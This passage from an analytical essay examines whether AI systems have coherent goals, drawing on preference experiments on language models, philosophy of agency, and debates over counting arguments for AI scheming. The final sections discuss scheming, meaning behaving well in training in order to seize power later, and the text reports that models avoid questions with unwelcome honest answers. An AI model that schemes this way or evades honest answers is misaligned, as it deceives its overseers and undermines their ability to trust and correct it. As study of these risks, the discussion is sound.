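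He also notes that a smarter agent may get more done despite being less coherent. Roughly, its effect is its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. With invented numbers, an agent with a capability of 10 that applies 90 per cent of it coherently achieves 9, while one with a capability of 100 that applies only half coherently achieves 50. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a critical reply, therefore proposes judging a system by its influence on its surroundings instead of its coherence. That is a sensible way to judge danger, but it does not show whether the system has a goal, since a flood has great influence without having one.

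### Asking language models what they prefer

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found evidence for the hypothesis in language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes by answering only "A" or "B", and swapped the order to cancel any bias towards the first option.

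Few models answer perfectly consistently, so the researchers gave each outcome a utility that varies randomly around an average. If outcome *x* has average μₓ and variance σₓ², the model should choose *x* over *y* with probability

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the probability is Φ(1), or about 84 per cent. The better one set of averages and variances predicts a model's answers, the more coherent the model is.

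This fit improved with scale. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of triples of outcomes formed a cycle like the traveller's. Choosing at random between each pair would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, since two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular. The larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average value of its prizes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

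"Utility Engineering" concludes that value systems have emerged in large language models "in a meaningful sense". In one of its results, OpenAI's GPT-4o seemed to value one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, doubted this result because the model had to choose between the options. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives from the same 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, and it favoured some countries. When they added a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" for every pair.

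They found similar instability in other tests. They gave five models survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered, and changed only the order of the options or whether the model replied with a number or in words. This often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries. In another test, models compared job applicants' cover letters written in different cultural styles, and some results shifted considerably when the models were asked for reasons before the rating.

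GPT-4o's neutral answer may not reflect its preferences, because training may have taught it to say that all lives are equal. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that it may deny valuing some lives more than others if asked directly. Thornley's test could help clarify this. If the model still has no preference between ten lives in one country and eleven in another, it has a gap in its preferences, whereas if it chooses the eleven, it was indifferent. Either result would make the ten-to-one exchange rate look more like a way of breaking ties. The two experiments aren't exactly comparable, because Khan and colleagues averaged ratings, while Mazeika and colleagues derived exchange rates from fitted curves. Khan and colleagues don't claim that such surveys are worthless, and they accept that models may have stable preferences in particular areas.

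A model can also be consistent on pairs of options but inconsistent elsewhere. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tested 16 model configurations on 100 "ladders", each with seven steps in order of preference. When Claude Opus 4.6 compared the steps directly, its choices matched that order 98.2 per cent of the time. But when models compared the steps with a statement from outside the ladder, their answers often contradicted the order. Similarly, a person might prefer €20 to €10, but choose €10 over a book and the same book over €20. The contradiction is within the model's own answers, so the researchers can't have caused it by putting the steps in the wrong order.

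### When the model has to do the work

All these models only stated their preferences. Choices can also reveal preferences, as a shopper's purchases do. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares the principles language models state with their decisions in concrete cases. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models from ten providers choose between tasks and then begin the one they chose. In one experiment, the models chose between a short and a long version of the same task. In the others, they chose which of two questions to answer or which of two pieces of professional work to start.

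The more capable models again had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. They also chose the short version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. Models strongly avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, and nearly all of them most preferred questions that led to the sort of thing they wrote when free to write anything.

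This is better evidence than a questionnaire because the choice has a consequence. A person who picks the long list has to sit through it, but nobody knows whether a language model bears an equivalent burden. Wang and colleagues set this question aside by defining a preference as a disposition to choose. They also had to correct for large biases in several models towards one position on the page. They report that concurrent work by Yamin and colleagues found only moderate coherence in models' revealed preferences.

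### Wrong in the same way, or wrong at random

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a follow-up to the 2023 survey on which Sohl-Dickstein also worked, measured coherence through models' mistakes. They ran a model repeatedly on the same task and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ among themselves. "Error incoherence" is variance divided by total error. Suppose that the right answer is 10. These invented sets of answers show how the measure works:

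| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 13, 13 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 11, 13, 15 | 9 | 2.67 | 0.23 |
| 7, 10, 13 | 0 | 6 | 1 |

The researchers tested models available in summer 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and safety questions. A larger share of a model's error was random when it reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models' errors were less random than smaller models' on easy tasks, but equally or more random on hard ones. Averaging several attempts reduced the randomness, as expected.

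They also trained small networks of different sizes to imitate a simple optimiser, which moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Both kinds of error fell as the networks got larger, but bias fell much faster than variance, which means the networks improved more at identifying the right target than at pursuing it consistently.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that when variance makes up a large share of a system's error, this tells us little about whether the system pursues a goal. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 counts as almost perfectly "incoherent", even though it hardly ever goes wrong by much, while a rock counts as perfectly coherent because it always does the same thing. The objection is right about what the ratio can show. An archer whose arrows scatter evenly around the bullseye has a definite target but scores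 1, the highest possible incoherence. Hägele and colleagues say they care about the make-up of the errors, not their number. They also acknowledge that their method needs a known right answer, which limits what it can reveal about open-ended or hidden goals.

### Consistent answers, consistent acts and a single goal

An agent can have consistent preferences and still act inconsistently, as the archer with a single goal does. A language model may give the same answer every time someone asks which painting it would save, and then lose track halfway through a long programming task. So larger models can have more consistent preferences, as Mazeika and colleagues found, even if scale doesn't reliably make errors on hard tasks less random, as Hägele and colleagues found.

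Neither result shows that a model has one ultimate goal. A utility function can add up any number of separate concerns, as the one that fitted Ruth's apples and pears did. Someone who cares about her children, her garden and the local football club could trade them off consistently without pursuing anything that unites them. Someone who cares about only one thing may still contradict herself constantly about how to get it.

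Sohl-Dickstein's survey combined these properties. He asked raters how well a single fixed utility function explained an entity's behaviour, how well that behaviour fitted a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. In the discussion of *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one commenter agrees that Google is less coherent than when it had fewer than ten employees, but another points out that the survey's wording combines at least two ideas. A large company may have more goals than a small one and still pursue each more reliably, so the raters may have disagreed partly because they were judging different things.

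None of these experiments measured Kosoy's *g*, so none tests her conjecture directly. To test it, researchers would have to find two utility functions that each explain a capable agent's behaviour well, work out the best policy for one, and measure how much utility that policy loses under the other. If the loss shrank as agents became more capable, that would support her conjecture, even if the agents still made random mistakes.

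A more capable agent also has more outcomes to rank consistently. A cat can't represent its owner moving house in ten years' time, so it has no contradictory preferences about the move, but a person can imagine it and has to weigh it against her job, her friends and her children's schools. Even a thousand outcomes make 499,500 pairs to rank. An agent that learns to resolve its old conflicts may also come to understand new outcomes that it has no settled way of ranking.

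## If the concept is loose, are goals unreal?

Greater capability doesn't guarantee an agent a single correct list of goals, and neither does any of the definitions. Some people conclude that nothing really has goals and that "goal" is only a word for patterns in behaviour. Their reasoning has five steps:

1. Every definition of "goal" leaves several lists of an agent's goals that fit it equally well.
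2. So there is no fact about which complete list is correct.
3. If the agent really had goals, there would be such a fact.
4. So the agent doesn't really have goals.
5. So talk of its goals is only a way of describing its behaviour.

Step 3 needs the most defence, because it treats doubt that an agent has a complete list of goals as doubt that it has any. Someone could deny that a cat has a complete list of goals and still hold that it has some, or that wanting a mouse explains why it waits at a mousehole better than wanting a nap does.

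### Against goal realism

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject what they call goal realism, the view that goals are "explanatorily fundamental" and that a system's behaviour follows from its goal. They prefer goal reductionism, the view that a trained AI learns many rules of thumb that activate in different situations. These rules produce its behaviour, which people, and perhaps the AI itself, may then summarise as a goal.

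The goal realism that Belrose and Pope reject is a stronger claim than realism about goals, which is only the view that an agent's goals don't depend on who describes the agent. Temperature isn't fundamental, since it depends on how molecules move, but a kettle's temperature doesn't depend on who measures it. Similarly, someone could reject goal realism in Belrose and Pope's sense and still think it's a fact that the cat wants the mouse.

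One of their arguments is about efficiency. Goals would be fundamental if a network had a "goal slot", separate from the machinery that achieves whatever goal the slot contains. They quote Beren Millidge, who points out that such a network would be less efficient than a specialised one, because it would have to keep information that is useless for its present goal in case it ever got a different one. A critic replied that evolution also shaped whole organisms, which still ended up with distinct parts. Millidge's argument does make a fully general slot unlikely. But people don't seem to have one either, since nobody can make a friend care about counting blades of grass just by swapping in that goal, and it doesn't follow that people have no goals.

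Another argument uses Fodor's frog. Belrose and Pope think Fodor was wrong to assume that the frog must have one exact inner goal. They hold that real representations are always fuzzy, and that the physical world "has no room for goals with precise contents". If they are right, the frog has no exact goal, but to conclude that it has no goal at all, we would also have to assume that real goals are exact.

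A similar argument is that agency is not a natural kind, meaning a category that reflects how the world is and not just what interests us. Gold is a natural kind, because every gold atom has 79 protons, whereas a weed is just a plant growing where someone doesn't want it. On this argument, agency is more like the category of weeds. Derek Parfit thought that whether someone is the same person as before comes down to other facts, such as how their memories and intentions connect. Similarly, once we know how a system maintains itself, processes information and models itself, there may be no further fact about whether it is an agent. People who hold this view can still find the concept useful. They mainly object to the idea that "real" agents maximise a utility function and that actual people are poor imitations of them.

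Others say that goals are part of how people represent the world, not part of the world itself. We could say that a bottle cap has the goal of keeping the drink in, since people made it for that, or that a man has no goals, because he just does things and afterwards tells a story about what he was after. But a man who finds one shop shut goes to another, while a cap that cracks does nothing else to keep the drink in, and that difference doesn't depend on how anyone describes them.

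A comment on jbkjr's summary of Dennett goes further and holds that there is never an observer-independent fact about whether one thing "is" another. If so, we have no more reason to doubt goals than chairs or planets. jbkjr also suggests that a person's own desires are what one part of the mind attributes to the rest. If that is right, noticing a desire in oneself isn't direct proof that goals are more than interpretations.

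### Rival interpretations

The strongest support for the sceptic's second step comes from the philosopher W. V. Quine. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist learning an unknown language. People say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past, so the linguist translates it as "rabbit". But "undetached rabbit part" fits the same occasions, because wherever there is a rabbit, there are rabbit parts. The linguist could point twice and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that, but she also has to translate "same", and she can adjust that translation to fit either reading of "gavagai". Quine concluded that rival translations could fit everything the speakers would ever say, and that there would then be no fact about which was right. This claim goes beyond underdetermination, where there may be a right answer that the evidence doesn't reveal.

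Donald Davidson applied the idea to beliefs and desires. A man who opens an umbrella in the rain may want to stay dry, or he may want to get wet and believe that umbrellas make people wet. Under Davidson's principle of charity, we should prefer interpretations on which people are mostly right. That counts against the second explanation, which would also require the man to have strange beliefs about roofs, baths and towels. But the principle gives us no reason to prefer "he wants to stay dry" to "he wants to keep his clothes dry" if he always wears clothes outdoors.

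Davidson didn't conclude that desires are unreal. He compared rival interpretations to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. On this comparison, the facts are whatever all the acceptable interpretations have in common. Presumably, on all of them the man has goals and opened the umbrella because of the rain, but the complete list of his goals may differ. The comparison may be too optimistic, because we have a formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit but none for converting one list of goals into another. Still, this kind of indeterminacy supports only the claim that no complete list is correct.

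### Mountains without edges

Nobody can say exactly where Mont Blanc ends and the valley begins. The number of mountains in the Alps also depends on how deep we decide the dip between two summits must be for them to count as two. The international mountaineering federation lists 82 summits above 4,000 metres, partly by requiring each one to rise at least 30 metres above the nearest pass. A stricter rule would give a shorter list, but both lists would describe the same terrain accurately. Under either rule, Mont Blanc is a mountain and is higher than the Matterhorn.

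A concept can be too loose to give a complete list and still apply to real things and support true comparisons between them, so the sceptic's third step is false as a general rule. This doesn't show that goals are real, because some loose concepts pick out nothing important. For example, the stars in a constellation may look like a group only from Earth, since they can be at very different distances. We need a further reason to think that goals are more like mountains than constellations.

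*We are confused about agency* compares agency to life. Living things share some principles, such as evolution, and some limits, such as those of thermodynamics, but they work through many different mechanisms. The post suggests that the same is true of agency, so there is probably no one elegant theory of agents with limited resources. By this comparison, unclear cases of agency are no reason to deny the clear ones, just as disagreement about whether viruses are alive is no reason to doubt that cats are.

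In the discussion of that post, a critic suggests that much of the looseness may come from our ignorance about agency. Biologists in 1900 didn't know that genes regulate one another in networks, so they lacked some of the concepts they needed to understand life. A better theory of agency might likewise answer questions that now seem to have no answer, but it might not supply a complete list of goals. Biologists now know a great deal about coral, yet whether they count a colony as one animal or thousands still depends on why they are counting.

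### A bar code with noise

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gives a positive reason to take goals seriously. He compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are abstract but useful. He contrasts these with "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, which is as well defined as a centre of gravity but explains nothing. He illustrates what makes a pattern real with a picture of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so the picture shows five black bars. A computer then adds noise to the picture.

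Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data takes fewer bits than that, even if nobody ever finds it. Suppose that describing the bars takes 50 bits (an invented figure) and that noise reverses each dot with probability *p*. The most efficient way of recording the exceptions then takes about 900 × *H*(*p*) bits, where

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

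These are the results for the noise levels in Dennett's pictures:

| Noise | Bits for the exceptions | Bits in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 123 |
| 10% | 422 | 472 |
| 25% | 730 | 780 |
| 33% | 823 | 873 |
| 50% | 900 | 950 |

At 33 per cent noise, mentioning the bars still makes the message a little shorter. At 50 per cent it makes the message longer, so by Dennett's test there is no pattern left. "The cat wants the mouse" is a similar description. It leaves out the moment when the cat stopped to scratch, but it replaces a much longer account of where the cat put its paws.

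Dennett accepts that two observers may see different patterns in the same data, and that no deeper fact makes one of them right. Suppose one observer sees bars that start at the left edge, while another sees the same bars two dots further right. The two patterns differ on 180 dots. If half of those dots fit one pattern, half fit the other, and the remaining 720 dots fit both, each observer must record as noise the 90 dots that fit only the other's pattern. Each then needs about 472 bits to describe the data.

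But a third observer could do better by saying that the bars have ragged edges two dots wide. She needs one bit for each of the 180 doubtful dots and, say, 60 bits for the rule, 240 in total. The best of these three descriptions doesn't specify exactly where the edges are. A loose description of a goal may likewise be more accurate than an exact one. If a mouse's behaviour fits "cheddar" and "any cheese" about equally well, "something cheesy" may be the best account of what it wants.

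By this test, a system has goals if mentioning them shortens the description of what it does, and one goal explains an act better than another if it shortens the description more. The test doesn't yield a complete list of the system's goals. Two lists might shorten the description equally, and the shortest description will leave out any goal that takes more bits to state than it saves.

A critic of Dennett objects that we can divide any set of data into pattern and noise in infinitely many ways, and that his test gives no good reason to call only some of the patterns real. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the test to decide what exists, but we can still compare how much two descriptions compress the data. Dennett would agree with a sceptic that a short description of behaviour is still a description of behaviour, but he would deny that it is *only* that, because the data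 determine which descriptions are shorter once we have chosen a language.

### Why do people agree?

John Wentworth (2023), in *Yes, It's Subjective, But Why All The Crabs?*, thinks that if agency depends on the observer, we should expect some disagreement about what counts as an agent, but we still have to explain why people agree so much. They nearly always agree that humans are agents and rocks aren't, and even when they disagree, they tend to accept the same sorts of evidence. He compares this to crab-like bodies, which have evolved several times from different ancestors, so it is easy to understand why crabs differ but puzzling that they look so alike.

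Wentworth thinks that Dennett's intentional stance is basically right but that it doesn't explain this agreement. He says such agreement usually arises because the world contains some structure that is useful to recognise for many purposes. He makes the same point about probability. A person could consistently believe that the more often the sun has risen, the less likely it is to rise tomorrow, yet hardly anyone does.

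*Abstractions are not Natural* argues instead that observers agree on concepts mainly because the observers are alike. In its example, two programs can turn the squares of a six-by-six grid black or white. One scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. The other scores points for black squares in the middle and white squares round the rim. If both programs have to be short, the first will probably develop a concept of "top half" and the second a concept of "rim", although both operate in the same world.

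A defender of Wentworth's general idea replied that this applies mostly to narrow or weak agents, and that more capable agents, whatever their goals, find it more efficient to use concepts that suit their surroundings. Humans can't see infrared light or radio waves, for example, but they came to need concepts of both.

The objection is strong for goals because nearly all the observers we can ask are human. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving. Nearly everyone described the shapes as characters who chased, fought or hid from one another. Agreement alone can't show that something has goals, since these viewers agreed about shapes that had none. Agreement is stronger evidence when it holds up in experiments like those on the cats that rubbed against a pole.

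Wentworth adds that people are bad at defining their own concepts, so to find out whether they agree, we should ask them for examples rather than definitions. This weakens the sceptic's first step, because repeated failure to define "goal" may show only that people are bad at definitions. He also warns that people may agree less than we expect, and suspects that this is true of "human values". People readily agree that a woman running for a bus has a goal, and usually that the goal is to catch the bus. They don't agree in the same way about everything she values, so the argument from agreement doesn't support a complete list of her values.

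### Goals as causes

Perhaps the best reply to the sceptic is that goals cause behaviour. Philosophers such as James Woodward hold that one thing causes another if changing the first, while keeping other relevant things fixed, would change the second. Suppose a chess program searches possible moves and scores the resulting positions. If a programmer reverses the sign of the score, the program starts trying to lose. Its rules and search depth stay the same, but it moves differently in many positions, and anyone who knows about the change can predict how.

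Suppose another program makes exactly the same moves by looking each one up in an enormous table. To make it try to lose, the programmer would have to replace the entries one by one, because no single change would redirect the rest. So on the causal view, two systems can behave identically even though only one has a goal as a separate cause of its behaviour. The rats that pressed less for pellets they had learned to dislike seem to have such a cause. The altered Sokoban network is weaker evidence, because the researchers changed its route and not its aim.

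Belrose and Pope use an imaginary hospital system to argue that an inner goal would tell us little about behaviour. The system asks a language model for *N* plans for an operation, has a classifier estimate each plan's risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and chooses the plan with the lowest estimate. They argue that if *N* were enormous, the system would pick plans that happen to fool the classifier, such as one in which staff keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, but that it wouldn't blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery.

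The example convincingly shows that "avoid lawsuits" is too broad a name for the system's inner objective. The system selects for a low score from one particular classifier, which isn't the same as avoiding lawsuits, and it can choose only among plans that the language model generates. But the inner objective still matters, because replacing the classifier with one that estimated cost would systematically change which plans the system chose.

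They also argue that behaviour is more basic than goals because an agent's goals can't change unless its behaviour changes in at least some possible situation. A change in goals that made no difference to behaviour in any situation would have no practical consequences. But the fact that goals and behaviour vary together doesn't show that behaviour is more basic. Changing a thermostat's setting always changes what the heating would do at some temperature, yet the setting helps cause the heating to come on. A critic makes the related point that a reductionist could identify goals with some mechanism inside the agent instead of with its behaviour.

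Armstrong and Mindermann's perverse cat is a harder case for Belrose and Pope. It wants to avoid the kitchen but behaves exactly like the competent cat. If someone could fix its incompetence without changing what it wants, it would start going to the sofa. Two agents with the same behaviour can therefore differ in a way that matters once someone changes their internals.

The causal argument is the strongest reason to think that some systems have goals, and that wanting pellets explains a rat's pressing better than habit does. But it applies to the fewest systems, because one made entirely of reflexes fails the test even if its goals look obvious from outside. It also doesn't give a complete list of a system's goals. One change inside a rat might make it press less for pellets, explore less and sleep more, and we would still have to decide whether the change had affected one goal or three.

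### Counting an AI's possible goals

Belrose and Pope reject goal realism as part of a dispute about whether AI systems will scheme, meaning behave well in training so that they can gain power later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had discussed an argument that they will. Almost any long-term goal might give an AI a reason to scheme, whereas an AI that earns high reward without scheming needs fairly specific goals. There are therefore "more" possible schemers, and, other things equal, we should expect training to produce one. Carlsmith puts more weight on a vaguer version, which is only that there seem to be many ways to get a schemer, so the possibility deserves to be taken seriously.

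Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn to add. There are 100 million pairs of numbers from 0 to 9,999, and 19,999 possible sums. A network that has seen 992 examples could fit them all and give any answers whatever to the rest, so the number of functions that fit is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992).

Almost none of the functions that fit the training examples gets even half of the remaining sums right, yet trained networks do learn to add. Other researchers have deliberately trained networks that are nearly perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones, so networks can learn bad solutions too. This means ordinary training isn't a random draw from the functions that fit.

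Counting arguments rely on the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability unless there is a reason to favour some. The philosopher Michael Huemer would restrict the principle to whatever is explanatorily fundamental. If goals explain behaviour, we might be allowed to assign equal probability to each goal. If they only summarise behaviour, we would have to assign equal probability to each behaviour instead, and the addition example shows that this works badly. Belrose and Pope don't accept Huemer's restriction, but they think people who worry about scheming tacitly assume something like it.

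The counting argument also requires goals to be separate items. Suppose a list of an AI's possible goals has one friendly entry, "help people", and nine unfriendly ones. If each entry is equally likely, the AI has a 10 per cent chance of being friendly. If we divide "help people" into nine entries, such as "help people learn" and "help people stay healthy", that chance rises to 50 per cent, although nothing about the AI has changed.

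*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the problem. The paradox concerns the probability that a straight line drawn at random across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. If we choose the line's two endpoints at random, the probability is 1/3. If we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, it is 1/2. If we choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle, it is 1/4. "At random" has no definite meaning until we know how the line was produced, and the post argues that the same is true of an AI's goals.

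A commenter replied that friendly goals will be a tiny share of the total under almost any reasonable way of counting. The post's author answered that hardly any of the possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet evolution often produces legs. The author still thinks counting gives some evidence, which Belrose and Pope deny.

Other critics of Belrose and Pope defend a weighted count. A simple function corresponds to more settings of a network's weights than a complicated one does, so counting the settings predicts that networks will learn to add. It may also predict that they will acquire goals their designers didn't want, because the simplest goal that earns reward may not be the intended one. One commenter asks what counting contributes once functions are weighted by simplicity. He points out that the agents that ran past the coin in CoinRun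 mostly learned to collect it when its position varied in a small percentage of training levels. Another replies that such evidence reveals little about a capable schemer, which would give the right answers in training whatever its goal was.

Weighting the count deals with the comparison with addition, but the conclusion then depends on what training favours, which nobody can find out by listing goals. Belrose and Pope are therefore right that the simple count is poor evidence. But the failure of that argument is not enough to support their own estimate that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. They briefly give other reasons, including a claim that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly.

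Goal reductionism doesn't remove the worry about scheming either. Belrose and Pope propose predicting an AI's goals from the behaviour in its training data, but they admit that it is an open question which patterns will dominate in unfamiliar situations. We don't need to decide whether an AI has a goal of gaining power before we ask whether it would behave well in tests and then seize resources once it had the chance.
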